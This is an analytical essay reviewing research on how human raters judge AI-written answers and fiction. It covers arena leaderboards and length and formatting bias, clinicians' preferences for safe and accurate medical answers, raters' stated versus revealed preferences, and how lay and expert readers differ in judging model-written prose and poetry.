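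Some models lost votes because of formatting, for reasons unrelated to their writing. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the connection Scale AI used, while most rivals' answers appeared with headings and bold. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI could have asked every model to format its answers, but chose to show the raw output. The adjustment seems fair in this case because the original ranking partly measured a technical setting.

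Scale AI also found that users, who watched both answers appear on screen, tended to prefer the one that took longer to load. It suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought. Caoui found that Arena voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores, and attributed this to the reasoning models' slowness. Both explanations sound plausible, but they imply opposite effects of waiting. People may behave differently on the two sites, or one or both patterns may come from something neither analysis measured.

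Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at tone and manner as well as length and formatting. For each of 10,000 English conversations on Arena from mid-2024, they asked a language model which of the two answers was wordier, more confident, more factually correct and so on, then checked how often people had chosen that answer. Their "strength" score is the share of pairs in which the answers differ in a trait, multiplied by the agreement between the trait and the votes, measured by kappa. For example, if one answer is more structured in 85% of pairs and people choose it in 60% of those pairs, kappa is 0.2 and the strength is 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17.

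Findeis and colleagues found that structured formatting had the highest score of any trait. Wordiness scored 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. These scores don't show that voters care more about formatting than facts. A language model judged which answer was more correct without checking sources, and if it missed many errors, the score for correctness would be too low. In many pairs, both answers may also have been correct. The scores for formatting and wordiness also overlap, because Findeis and colleagues scored each trait separately.

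The same researchers also compared expert and non-expert raters on MultiPref, the collection of crowdworkers' choices that Kaufmann and colleagues used to study response times. Two experts and two non-experts judged each pair. Wordiness scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 for both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge. Experts were also slightly less drawn to structured formatting, but the two groups barely differed on bold and italics. Expertise seems to weaken these preferences without removing them. The experts may have been better at spotting padding, or they may have wanted shorter answers because they already knew the background.

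In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, people again tended to choose wordier, more confident and more factually correct answers. Their taste in tone differed, though, and they preferred polite, less casual language. A friendly, breezy style that wins votes when the user asks for a joke may lose them when the user asks about abortion. Style control that uses one coefficient per feature averages over such differences.

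### Does adjusting for length remove a bias or a quality?

The main objection to style control is that long answers are often more thorough. On one site, voters might read everything and prefer model A because it covers points that model B leaves out. On another, voters might skim and prefer A because its padded answers look more substantial. If the votes and answer lengths are the same on both sites, style control lowers A's rating equally on both, which corrects an error on the second site but removes credit that A earned on the first.

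Operators disagree about how to describe the adjusted ratings. Scale AI presents its ratings as a measure of underlying capability rather than superficial presentation. Li and colleagues also aimed to get closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", though they acknowledged that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the adjusted rating as the preference for a model that remains after accounting for the measured features, and they reject the idea that it is pure skill.

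Outside evidence is mixed on whether arena voters reward style over substance. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone hides factual errors, so at least one feature of style can mislead people. Critics such as the data company Surge AI go further, arguing that Arena voters reward appearance over accuracy. But the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment mostly rejected padding, so the long answers that win in arenas may offer more than length, unless arena voters read less carefully than those raters.

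Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the French ranking made it agree less with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, whereas it should agree more if the adjustment removed only bias. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 0.717 to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the other six benchmarks they used, which covered mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning.

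The differences between the unadjusted and formatting-adjusted figures were all small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with the Epoch index covered only 38 models, and the two that moved most on the public leaderboard, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, weren't among them. The benchmarks are also a poor guide to writing. A model can answer physics questions very well and still write lifeless stories, so an adjustment that makes a ranking worse at predicting physics scores could make it better at identifying good prose. The results undermine the claim that style control reveals technical ability, but they can't show whether it helps identify the better writer.

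Caoui avoids the question of bias by treating style as something consumers want, like the design of a car. He estimates that the value people got from chatbots rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more capable models and the rest from answers that better suited people's taste in things like tone, readability and formatting. For practical advice, the share due to taste was between 44% and 47%. On this view, a ranking that removes style leaves out much of what makes a chatbot worth using.

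That argument works best for features that matter only because people enjoy reading them. If someone enjoys a cheerful answer about pasta, their vote accurately records that enjoyment. The argument is weaker when style affects what people believe, because a voter who picks a confident answer about a medicine wants correct information and may not have got it. Votes also measure how appealing an answer is on first reading rather than how useful it turns out to be.

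Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model ranks tenth on both, length and formatting probably don't explain its position, but a model that ranks second on one and 28th on the other depends heavily on them. Readers can then decide how much that matters for their purposes. This is sensible advice, but comparing the rankings shows only the effect of features that were measured. A developer whose model loses points for bold text could train it to use vivid imagery or flattery instead, and the length and formatting adjustments would not correct for that.

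### When clinicians also scored the substance

The best way to tell whether raters' preferences are misguided is to ask them about substance separately. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues did this for medical answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026). More than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from unnamed models. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 meant the answer had a clinically meaningful problem.

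In about 5,200 comparisons, the same clinician gave complete scores to both answers. The table shows how the chosen answer compared with the rejected one.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study rarely preferred an answer they considered more harmful or less accurate. When they saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 ÷ 58), and when they saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the preferred answer was no less harmful than the other in 46% of choices and no more accurate in 39%. But most of those cases were ties, and a clinician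 who considers two answers equally safe has to choose on some other basis.

The agreement between the clinicians' choices and their scores may be exaggerated, because the same person gave both. A clinician who liked an answer for its clear layout may also have scored it as more accurate, through the halo effect. If a confident tone hid a dangerous error, the clinician would have missed it in both judgements. A stronger test would use scores from other clinicians who checked each claim against medical guidelines and didn't know which answer the first clinician chose.

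The researchers also compared how well different groups of features predicted the choices, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call the "surface signal", scored slightly higher, at 0.588. The researchers converted these scores to shares of 48.3% and 51.6%, and concluded that surface features outweigh safety.

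The label "surface" is misleading because clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and they can't judge whether an answer is complete without following its content. For example, omitting when to call an ambulance makes an answer about chest pain both less complete and less safe. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate scores, so the shares don't show how many votes were won by style and how many by safety. An analysis with length alone in the surface group would be more informative.

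Preferred answers tended to be longer, but clinicians marked 49.7% of the longer answers as failing on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of the shorter ones. This seems to be evidence against treating length as a sign of quality, although longer cases also had higher failure rates, and a complicated case probably draws a longer answer. Both percentages are also higher than the harmlessness failure rate of any model in the paper's main results, where the maximum was 18%. The two sets of figures evidently don't measure quite the same thing, so the size of the difference between longer and shorter answers isn't reliable.

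The comparison of whole models is more worrying for anyone choosing a medical chatbot from a leaderboard. The clinicians' favourite, gpt-oss-120b, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B came second from last, although its rate was only 6.8%. These figures don't prove that clinicians favoured dangerous models, because different models answered different questions. Some had to interpret heart traces from images, which was much harder, while others received only text.

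Elhassan and colleagues also tried an alternative to style control. Before calculating the ranking, they reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the other answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the order of the models without penalising long answers. But the method requires raters to score the substance of every answer, and for a short story they would first have to agree on what counts as substance.

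## What raters say they value and what they reward

Researchers can find out what raters count as substance by asking them before they read anything. The raters' answers are called stated preferences, and the preferences a researcher infers from their later choices are called revealed preferences. A rater who says accuracy matters most may still give the highest scores to the longest answers, perhaps without realising it.

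*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people said they valued in AI models and how the same people scored the models' answers. In November and December 2023, 1,500 participants recruited on Prolific first used sliders to rate how important various qualities were. One statement was "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Participants then held about six conversations each, on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer to the opening message had done on seven of the same qualities, and how much each quality had mattered in their choice.

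### What the scores went with

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Chen and colleagues used 29,347 of these first answers, written by 21 models and scored by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each text, seven meant to capture the qualities in the survey and five that the survey hadn't asked about. They compared only answers to the same message from the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

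The table shows how many points an answer's score rose or fell for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding the other features constant.

| Text feature | Quality it was meant to capture | Average stated importance (0–100) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | 89.6 | +3.69 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | 88.7 | −0.51 |
| Few cut-off or repetitive passages | Fluency | 86.8 | +1.58 |
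| Phrases urging caution | Safety | 80.5 | +0.05 |
| Phrases introducing other viewpoints | Diversity of views | 76.0 | +0.65 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | 69.8 | −0.07 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Shared values | 54.2 | +0.83 |
| Length | Not in survey | – | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | Not in survey | – | +1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | Not in survey | – | +0.19 |
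| Praise and validation | Not in survey | – | +0.09 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | Not in survey | – | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, as it often does in arena votes. The effect is modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst scores in a conversation. Longer answers may also have partly deserved their higher scores. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to use no more than 50 words, and the median answer had 57, so a few extra words could add a useful fact. Four such answers take about a minute to read, so participants had less reason to skim than they would with two long stories. The models are now obsolete and current answers are usually much longer, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

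### Did people reward what they said they valued?

Most participants rated nearly everything as important, so Chen and colleagues looked at how far each person placed a quality above or below their own average. They then let the reward for a feature depend on that priority:

reward for a feature = b + c × stated priority

Here b is the reward a quality gets from someone who gives it average importance, and c is the extra reward it gets from someone who rates its importance one standard deviation higher. If people reward what they say they value, c should be positive.

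For the seven text measures, c averaged 0.09 points, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. But several of the measures were poor. One used the number of capitalised words to measure factuality, though "The capital of France is Lyon" contains as many as the correct answer. Participants' own ratings of how factual an answer was were almost unrelated to this count and more strongly related to length.

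The researchers therefore tried two other measures based on participants' impressions. One combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted an impression, such as that an answer was factual. The other used only the model's reputation, meaning how factual, for example, other participants had found its answers. When the researchers analysed all three kinds of measure together, c averaged 0.00 for the original text measures, 0.33 for the combinations and 0.85 for the reputations. People who cared more about factuality did give higher scores to models that others considered factual.

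Models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others, so the researchers checked whether the match reflected only general quality. After they removed each model's overall reputation, c was still 0.29. When they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, such as factuality with creativity, the average fell to about zero.

Reputations also average many people's impressions, so they are less noisy than a measure of one short text, which could explain some of their advantage. A reputation for factuality also isn't the same as being correct. If length makes answers seem more factual, people who care about accuracy could prefer a wordy model that is no more accurate.

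### People who asked for shorter answers

Participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used rules to detect requests about length and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. They gave each person a net score, the share of conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. They then checked whether it predicted how that person scored length in a different conversation.

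People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. For example, someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a net score of 0.2. The estimated effect was −6.16 points per unit, so this person would give about 1.2 points less for a standard deviation of extra length than someone who never mentioned length, though they would usually still reward it. The pattern also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing scores they had already given.

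Raters' complaints predicted how they scored later answers, which is evidence that they have some insight into what affects their scores. The seven relative priorities did not detectably improve the prediction, probably because none of them is about length. People seem to reveal more about a feature when they comment on it directly.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Requests for longer answers were much more common, so they may account for most of the result. The rules also missed roughly four in five requests of either kind. Comments didn't detectably predict scores from the same conversation, possibly because people were commenting on later replies. Even someone who knows they like long answers may not realise that length makes an answer seem more factual to them.

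Participants differed in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, the average reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those rewards follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers when the other features were equal.

### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. The researchers showed each person the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Stated preferences therefore seem fairly stable, although it's easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% of participants chose to edit their descriptions.

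Each participant then talked to four unnamed models based on Meta's Llama. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first answer. If the models were equally popular, each would get 25%.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 scores and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 scores | 28.5% | 355 characters |
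| Unmodified | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 characters |

A written description made the model less popular than no description. Length explains much of the difference, so the result is weak evidence that people describe their preferences badly. Every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the 93-character gap between the described and trained models would multiply the odds by about 1.5, and the observed factor was 1.6 to 1.8. The descriptions also weren't a clean test of stated preferences, because some contained only demographic details and others mixed people's statements with their past conversations and scores.

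People also rewarded qualities other than length. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. With length held constant, participants' preference ratings on a 100-point scale were 4.9 points higher for each extra point for specific, tailored content, and 2.3 points higher for each extra point for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Unlike the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, these participants were being flattered themselves. But the link with sycophancy is a correlation, and the agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

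Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to rank the four conversations and to score each one separately. The top-ranked conversation had the highest score in only 68.8% of cases. Because people's own answers can differ this much within minutes, even a perfect description of their taste would sometimes fail to predict their choice.

### Readers' tastes in creative writing

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, compared stated and revealed preferences in creative writing. They asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the importance of 12 qualities, including a gripping plot and "skillful and rich language". Each reader then chose the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The texts were 150 words long, and most were extracts from human writing. Three people judged each pair, and they barely agreed, with an average kappa of 0.14.

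The best model based on a reader's own past choices correctly predicted 75.8% of new ones, compared with 62.4% for the best model that used survey answers. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes are of limited use, but the real gap is probably smaller. They trained the first model in ten rounds and kept the round that did best on the test, which had only ten choices. With the same selection, random guessing would average about 74%. Successive training rounds resemble one another, so the selection probably inflated the model's score by less than it would for random guessing, but it's hard to know by how much.

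Comparisons without this problem show almost no gap. A simpler model trained on past choices predicted readers' choices correctly about 62% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 61.4% of the time given only a reader's survey answers and demographic details, and did equally well with a profile based on 90 of the reader's choices. That doesn't prove that the survey captured individual taste, because a model based only on what most readers like could also beat chance.

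Some stated tastes did match people's choices. All nine readers in one group said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and the group favoured suspenseful texts. Majority votes across all readers favoured suspense, vivid sensory imagery and, less strongly, metaphor. So readers may like the kind of imagery that critics complain about in model-written fiction, at least in small amounts. But the texts differed in many other ways, and readers can't tell from 150 words whether an image suits the rest of a story.

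Only six readers preferred human writing to model writing overall. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human authors, because the researchers took their extracts from random points in the original works, while the models wrote new pieces on a given theme.

### Why statements and choices differ

Poor self-knowledge probably explains some of the gap, but people can also know what they like and struggle to describe it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from 13 earlier ones, and 71% from their instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the earlier choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but people found this hard to do themselves. Describing what makes a good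 story is presumably even harder than describing how to choose between lotteries.

In PRISM, poor text measures explain more of the gap between what raters say they value and what they reward. Participants' stated priorities seemed unrelated to what they rewarded when the researchers counted words and phrases in the text, but not when they used other people's impressions of it. A researcher who had used only the counts could easily have concluded that participants didn't know what they valued.

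Preferences also depend on the request. In PRISM, the reward for length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and the reward for relevance was 1.43 points lower. A survey that asks once about AI answers in general can't show this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some raters have no settled preference and construct one from whatever cues the question provides. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. But this filtering can also remove people with unusual views, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better.

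### What to ask raters about their votes

If raters lack self-knowledge, their written reasons can't show what caused their votes. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave had almost no association with the relevant text measure (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match) or with length (0.05). They were much more strongly associated with how well participants thought the answer did on the quality they named (0.55). "I chose it because it was factual" therefore seems to be a fair report of an impression, but it doesn't show whether facts, length or a confident tone created that impression.

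If the main problem is poor text measures, raters' stated reasons are more useful than they look, and a project should check them against independent judgements of the quality the rater named instead of word counts. For example, a fact-checker could test whether the answer was factual. Reasons can also reflect some memory of a real choice. In Wu's swap experiment, some people who didn't report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

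If preferences depend on the request, raters should explain individual votes instead of stating general priorities once.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing direct questions about visible properties such as length. For two versions of the bear story, a project could ask raters whether each was too long and whether the imagery made the plot harder to follow. These questions should come after the vote, because asking about imagery could make raters notice imagery they would have ignored.

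## How lay readers and experts judge fiction and poetry

Trained writers and ordinary readers can disagree about which of two passages is better written. The experts may see faults that lay readers miss, or the two groups may want different things from a story. To find out which explanation is right, researchers need both groups to judge the same texts with similar care, and few studies have done this.

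### Poems that are easy to follow

A much-discussed 2024 poetry study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used no expert readers. They took poems by ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT 3.5, which is now obsolete, for short poems in each poet's style. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell which poems came from AI. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance. In the other, 696 people rated five poems by poets and five by ChatGPT for overall quality and 13 specific qualities.

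The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale. The gap was widest for rhythm (1.17 points) and close to zero for originality (0.06). Every AI poem had a higher average rating for overall quality than every human poem. If people liked the two kinds equally, the chance of ten poems falling into that order would be 1 in 252.

Ten poems are a small sample. Porter and Machery took the human-written ones from a poetry website and skipped each poet's ten most popular. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* calls the site questionable and notes that Lasky, the only living poet in the study, doesn't appear on it.

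Porter and Machery think non-experts preferred poems they could easily understand. ChatGPT's imitation of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, whereas T.S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" mocks a defunct newspaper and refers to a 17th-century French moralist. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. About 90% of these participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

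Hurry may also have contributed. People in the rating experiment received $2, which the researchers put at $11.99 an hour, so a typical person took about ten minutes. That left about a minute to read each poem and answer 15 questions about it. Almost anyone would find Eliot obscure at that pace. The study can't show whether the same people would have liked his poem more after a second reading.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who read the AI poems much more closely, criticised the study at length in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Marcus, in *On hype and the unbearable banality*, quotes his view that the imitations might be by "a supremely untalented poet who had never read any of the poems". Davis knew which poems were by AI, though, and Porter and Machery's participants rated poems 0.81 points lower for overall quality when told that AI had written them than when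 told that a person had, regardless of the real author. But the AI poems' lead didn't depend on a label, since people who were told nothing about authorship also preferred them, according to a press release on Nature Asia.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Mete Ismayilzada, Claire Stevenson and Lonneke van der Plas asked lay and expert readers to rate five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 language models. Non-experts rated the models' stories as more creative, while the experts' ratings mostly matched automatic measures on which the human stories were more novel and surprising. Each story takes less than half a minute to read, so skimming probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

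### The same passages, two groups of readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment with longer texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, were given the same task and instructions. The instructions included 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what the new passage should contain.

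The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training a separate copy further on each author's books. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded the original passage on which each test was based from the training data.

The 28 writers then served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Every reader saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a real passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI passage, with its share of the votes in brackets.

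| Question | How the model was prepared | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Instructions only | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Better written | Fine-tuned on the author | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style | Instructions only | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned on the author | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

These odds ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. Each one divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, and since one wins whenever the other loses, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Take the 58% in the second row:

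odds that AI wins = 0.58 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.38

odds ratio = 1.38 × 1.38 ≈ 1.9

The same relationship gives the approximate shares for the rows with instructions only. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human passages in those rows as six- to eight-fold, but the experts voted for human passages by less than three to one.

Experts still clearly preferred the human writing, while lay readers leaned towards the AI writing on quality. Fine-tuning then moved both groups towards AI. For a given author, the AI passage's share of all votes on quality typically rose by about 13 percentage points.

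### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) evidently reports the same experiment. The number of writers, the list of 50 authors, the number of pairs, the ethics approval number and the experts' agreement figures all match. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other. The 2026 paper has 131 lay readers, who may or may not be among the 516.

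The papers also count votes differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had three experts judge each pair and report which passage the majority chose. By that count, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of the 150 pairs with instructions only, although it won about 73% of their individual votes. Majority voting usually makes a preference like this look larger, so the higher figure isn't a stronger finding.

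The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI prose is less certain than the odds ratio suggests. A majority of experts chose the AI passage in 62% of 90 pairs. The 95% interval would run from about 52% to 72% even if the pairs were independent, and they weren't, because they contained only 30 different AI passages, each matched against three human ones. The main statistical analysis accounts for readers judging many pairs but not for the small number of texts. The lay readers' preference is more certain. When the two groups' votes were pooled, readers preferred the AI's prose for 28 of the 30 authors, though lay readers cast seven-eighths of those votes.

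The human passages were also imitations, written for $75 each. The researchers left out real passages because readers might recognise them, so no reader compared the AI's writing with Han Kang's own. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model could match or beat promising young writers at pastiche, but not that it wrote better than the authors it imitated.

### Why the experts marked down ordinary AI prose

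Training is the obvious explanation for the gap between the groups, but some of the gap could reflect effort, because the experts were also paid more. They earned $75 for ten judgements of quality, or $7.50 a pair. Lay readers earned roughly $15 an hour, so they would have had to spend half an hour on a pair to earn as much. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but an average reader needs about three and a half minutes to read two 450-word passages, so the cutoff could have missed people who skimmed. Everyone had to write two or three sentences of explanation, which probably discouraged the worst skimming. Paying both groups the same in an experiment would help to measure how much of the gap reflects effort.

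The experts may also have recognised AI writing and voted against it. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions only but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When the AI had only instructions, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like. Lay readers didn't penalise such passages.

The experts may have disliked faults in the AI prose itself, and the density of clichés did account for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and their choices. Or they may have recognised a familiar chatbot style and marked it down because they disapprove of AI. The researchers told nobody who had written what, but readers can still identify an author who has a recognisable style. The poetry study shows how much just believing that AI wrote something can lower a rating.

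Chakrabarty and Dhillon also compared the reasons readers gave. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed, was well organised or easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or beautiful without explaining how it achieved that. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay readers, and more often quoted particular lines or discussed the narrator's point of view. In one pair, a passage about a character called Kant was full of internet slang. An expert chose it because the slang brought the character to life, while a lay reader had to reread it and preferred the simpler version.

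Whether a lay reader's complaint about style is a mistake can depend on what the reader is judging. One reader, given an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so their length would be a poor reason to call the passage a bad imitation, though a good reason not to enjoy it.

Longer explanations don't prove closer reading. Experts know how to write about prose, and people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. The experts also didn't always look for subtler things. Several weeks after the test, 21 of the writers learned in interviews that they had often preferred AI passages. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more original one. This suggests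 the writer took a shortcut, although they said it after learning that AI had written the passages, which might by itself have changed their opinion.

Experts and lay readers were sometimes impressed by the same effects. In one comparison, both preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson. The lay reader admired an image of a wild berry that memory makes sweeter. The expert quoted a sentence in which a missing woman's absence "became a presence of its own" and praised its rhythm, though critics of overused effects in model-written fiction might well object to that line.

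### Are there two kinds of reader?

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) argues that studies of AI fiction disagree because readers value different things. The paper pools five earlier collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 raters in total, and concludes that most raters fit one of two profiles. "Surface-focused" readers, mostly lay, care about readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. "Holistic" readers, mostly experts, care about themes, rhetorical variety and changes of mood.

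The researchers inferred what each rater cared about from the rater's scores, because nobody had asked the raters. They measured 17 features of every story, such as average sentence length and how much the mood varied. For each pair of stories that a rater had scored differently, they recorded which one scored higher and how the two differed on those features. They trained a separate program for each rater to predict the higher-scoring story from those differences, and noted how heavily it relied on each feature. They then used a standard method to sort raters with similar patterns of reliance into two groups.

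The sorting program split the raters into two groups that matched their expertise, even though it had no data on who was an expert. But the split may reflect which collection each rater came from, because the raters had read very different things.

| Raters | Number | Texts they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | 68 | 122 film synopses of about 80 words |
| Crowdworkers | 10 | 1,056 short stories, mostly by early story generators |
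| Creative-writing students | 10 | 65 comic stories about a fight with a pterodactyl |
| Writers and other literary professionals | 7 | 48 stories, 12 of them from *The New Yorker* |
| Editors, scholars and teachers | 6 | 180 film synopses of about 600 words |

The business students and most crowdworkers were in the surface-focused group, the professionals in the last two rows were mostly in the holistic group, and the creative-writing students were in both. No professional judged the 80-word synopses that the business students read, and no business student judged a *New Yorker* story. A synopsis that short has little room to develop a theme or change the mood, so the business students had little chance to reward either.

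The professionals' profile has a similar problem. In the last collection, six of them compared synopses by the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4, and nearly always preferred Pron's. GPT-4's synopses were also far more cheerful, with an average sentiment score of 0.78 against 0.05 for Pron's. If the professionals were actually reacting to GPT-4's clichés, which weren't among the 17 features, their profile would still have shown a preference for less cheerful texts. A profile inferred this way may describe how Pron's writing differs from GPT-4's rather than what the professionals value.

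Thirteen experts are too few for firm conclusions. They also read different texts from everyone else, a problem that recruiting more experts wouldn't fix. Some of the measurements also look wrong. Vocabulary variety is one of the features that supposedly define the surface-focused reader, but its average scores are negative in several cases, including both kinds of synopsis that the business students read. The formula divides one count by another, so it can't produce a negative number.

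Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that "expert" meant different things in different collections. The evidence for exactly two kinds of reader is weak, but their broader idea that readers weigh qualities differently is plausible. The MFA experiment supports that idea better because both groups judged the same pairs.

### Seven readers and sixty pairs

Stories by newer models are harder to judge because they are closer in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers, and the other from a model that doesn't. The readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60.0% of votes at GPT-5's automatic reasoning setting and 62.9% at its high setting, but preferred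 DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 in only 42.9%.

The readers agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict. Across the six questions, two readers gave the same answer 53.8% of the time, and a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa was 0.070. Raters in an earlier study with the same criteria reached about 0.72, but those stories differed much more in quality.

Most readers probably read both stories before answering the questions, since the median time of 5.2 minutes a pair was long enough to do so. One reader had a median of 108 seconds. Even with no time spent on the questions, that implies a speed of about 500 words a minute, faster than Carver's figure for skimming. The researchers kept this reader's votes because the student was an English major who also read professionally. Leaving them out changed the overall results by only two to four points, about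 as much as leaving out some of the slower readers did.

The reasoning model tended to win more of the readers' votes when its sentences were shorter than its rival's by a wider margin (a correlation of −0.59, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation). Within the GPT pairs alone, the correlation was −0.55. Readers may have used sentence length as a shortcut, since short sentences are easy to notice and read, but stories with short sentences may also have had more dialogue or action.

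The correlation is probably too high. The seven readers agreed so little on their overall favourite that their average vote is very noisy, and its true correlation with any feature shouldn't exceed about 0.47 in either direction. The 60 pairs also came from only 20 story ideas. A weaker link is still plausible. An LLM judge also gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, and its combined scores favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs.

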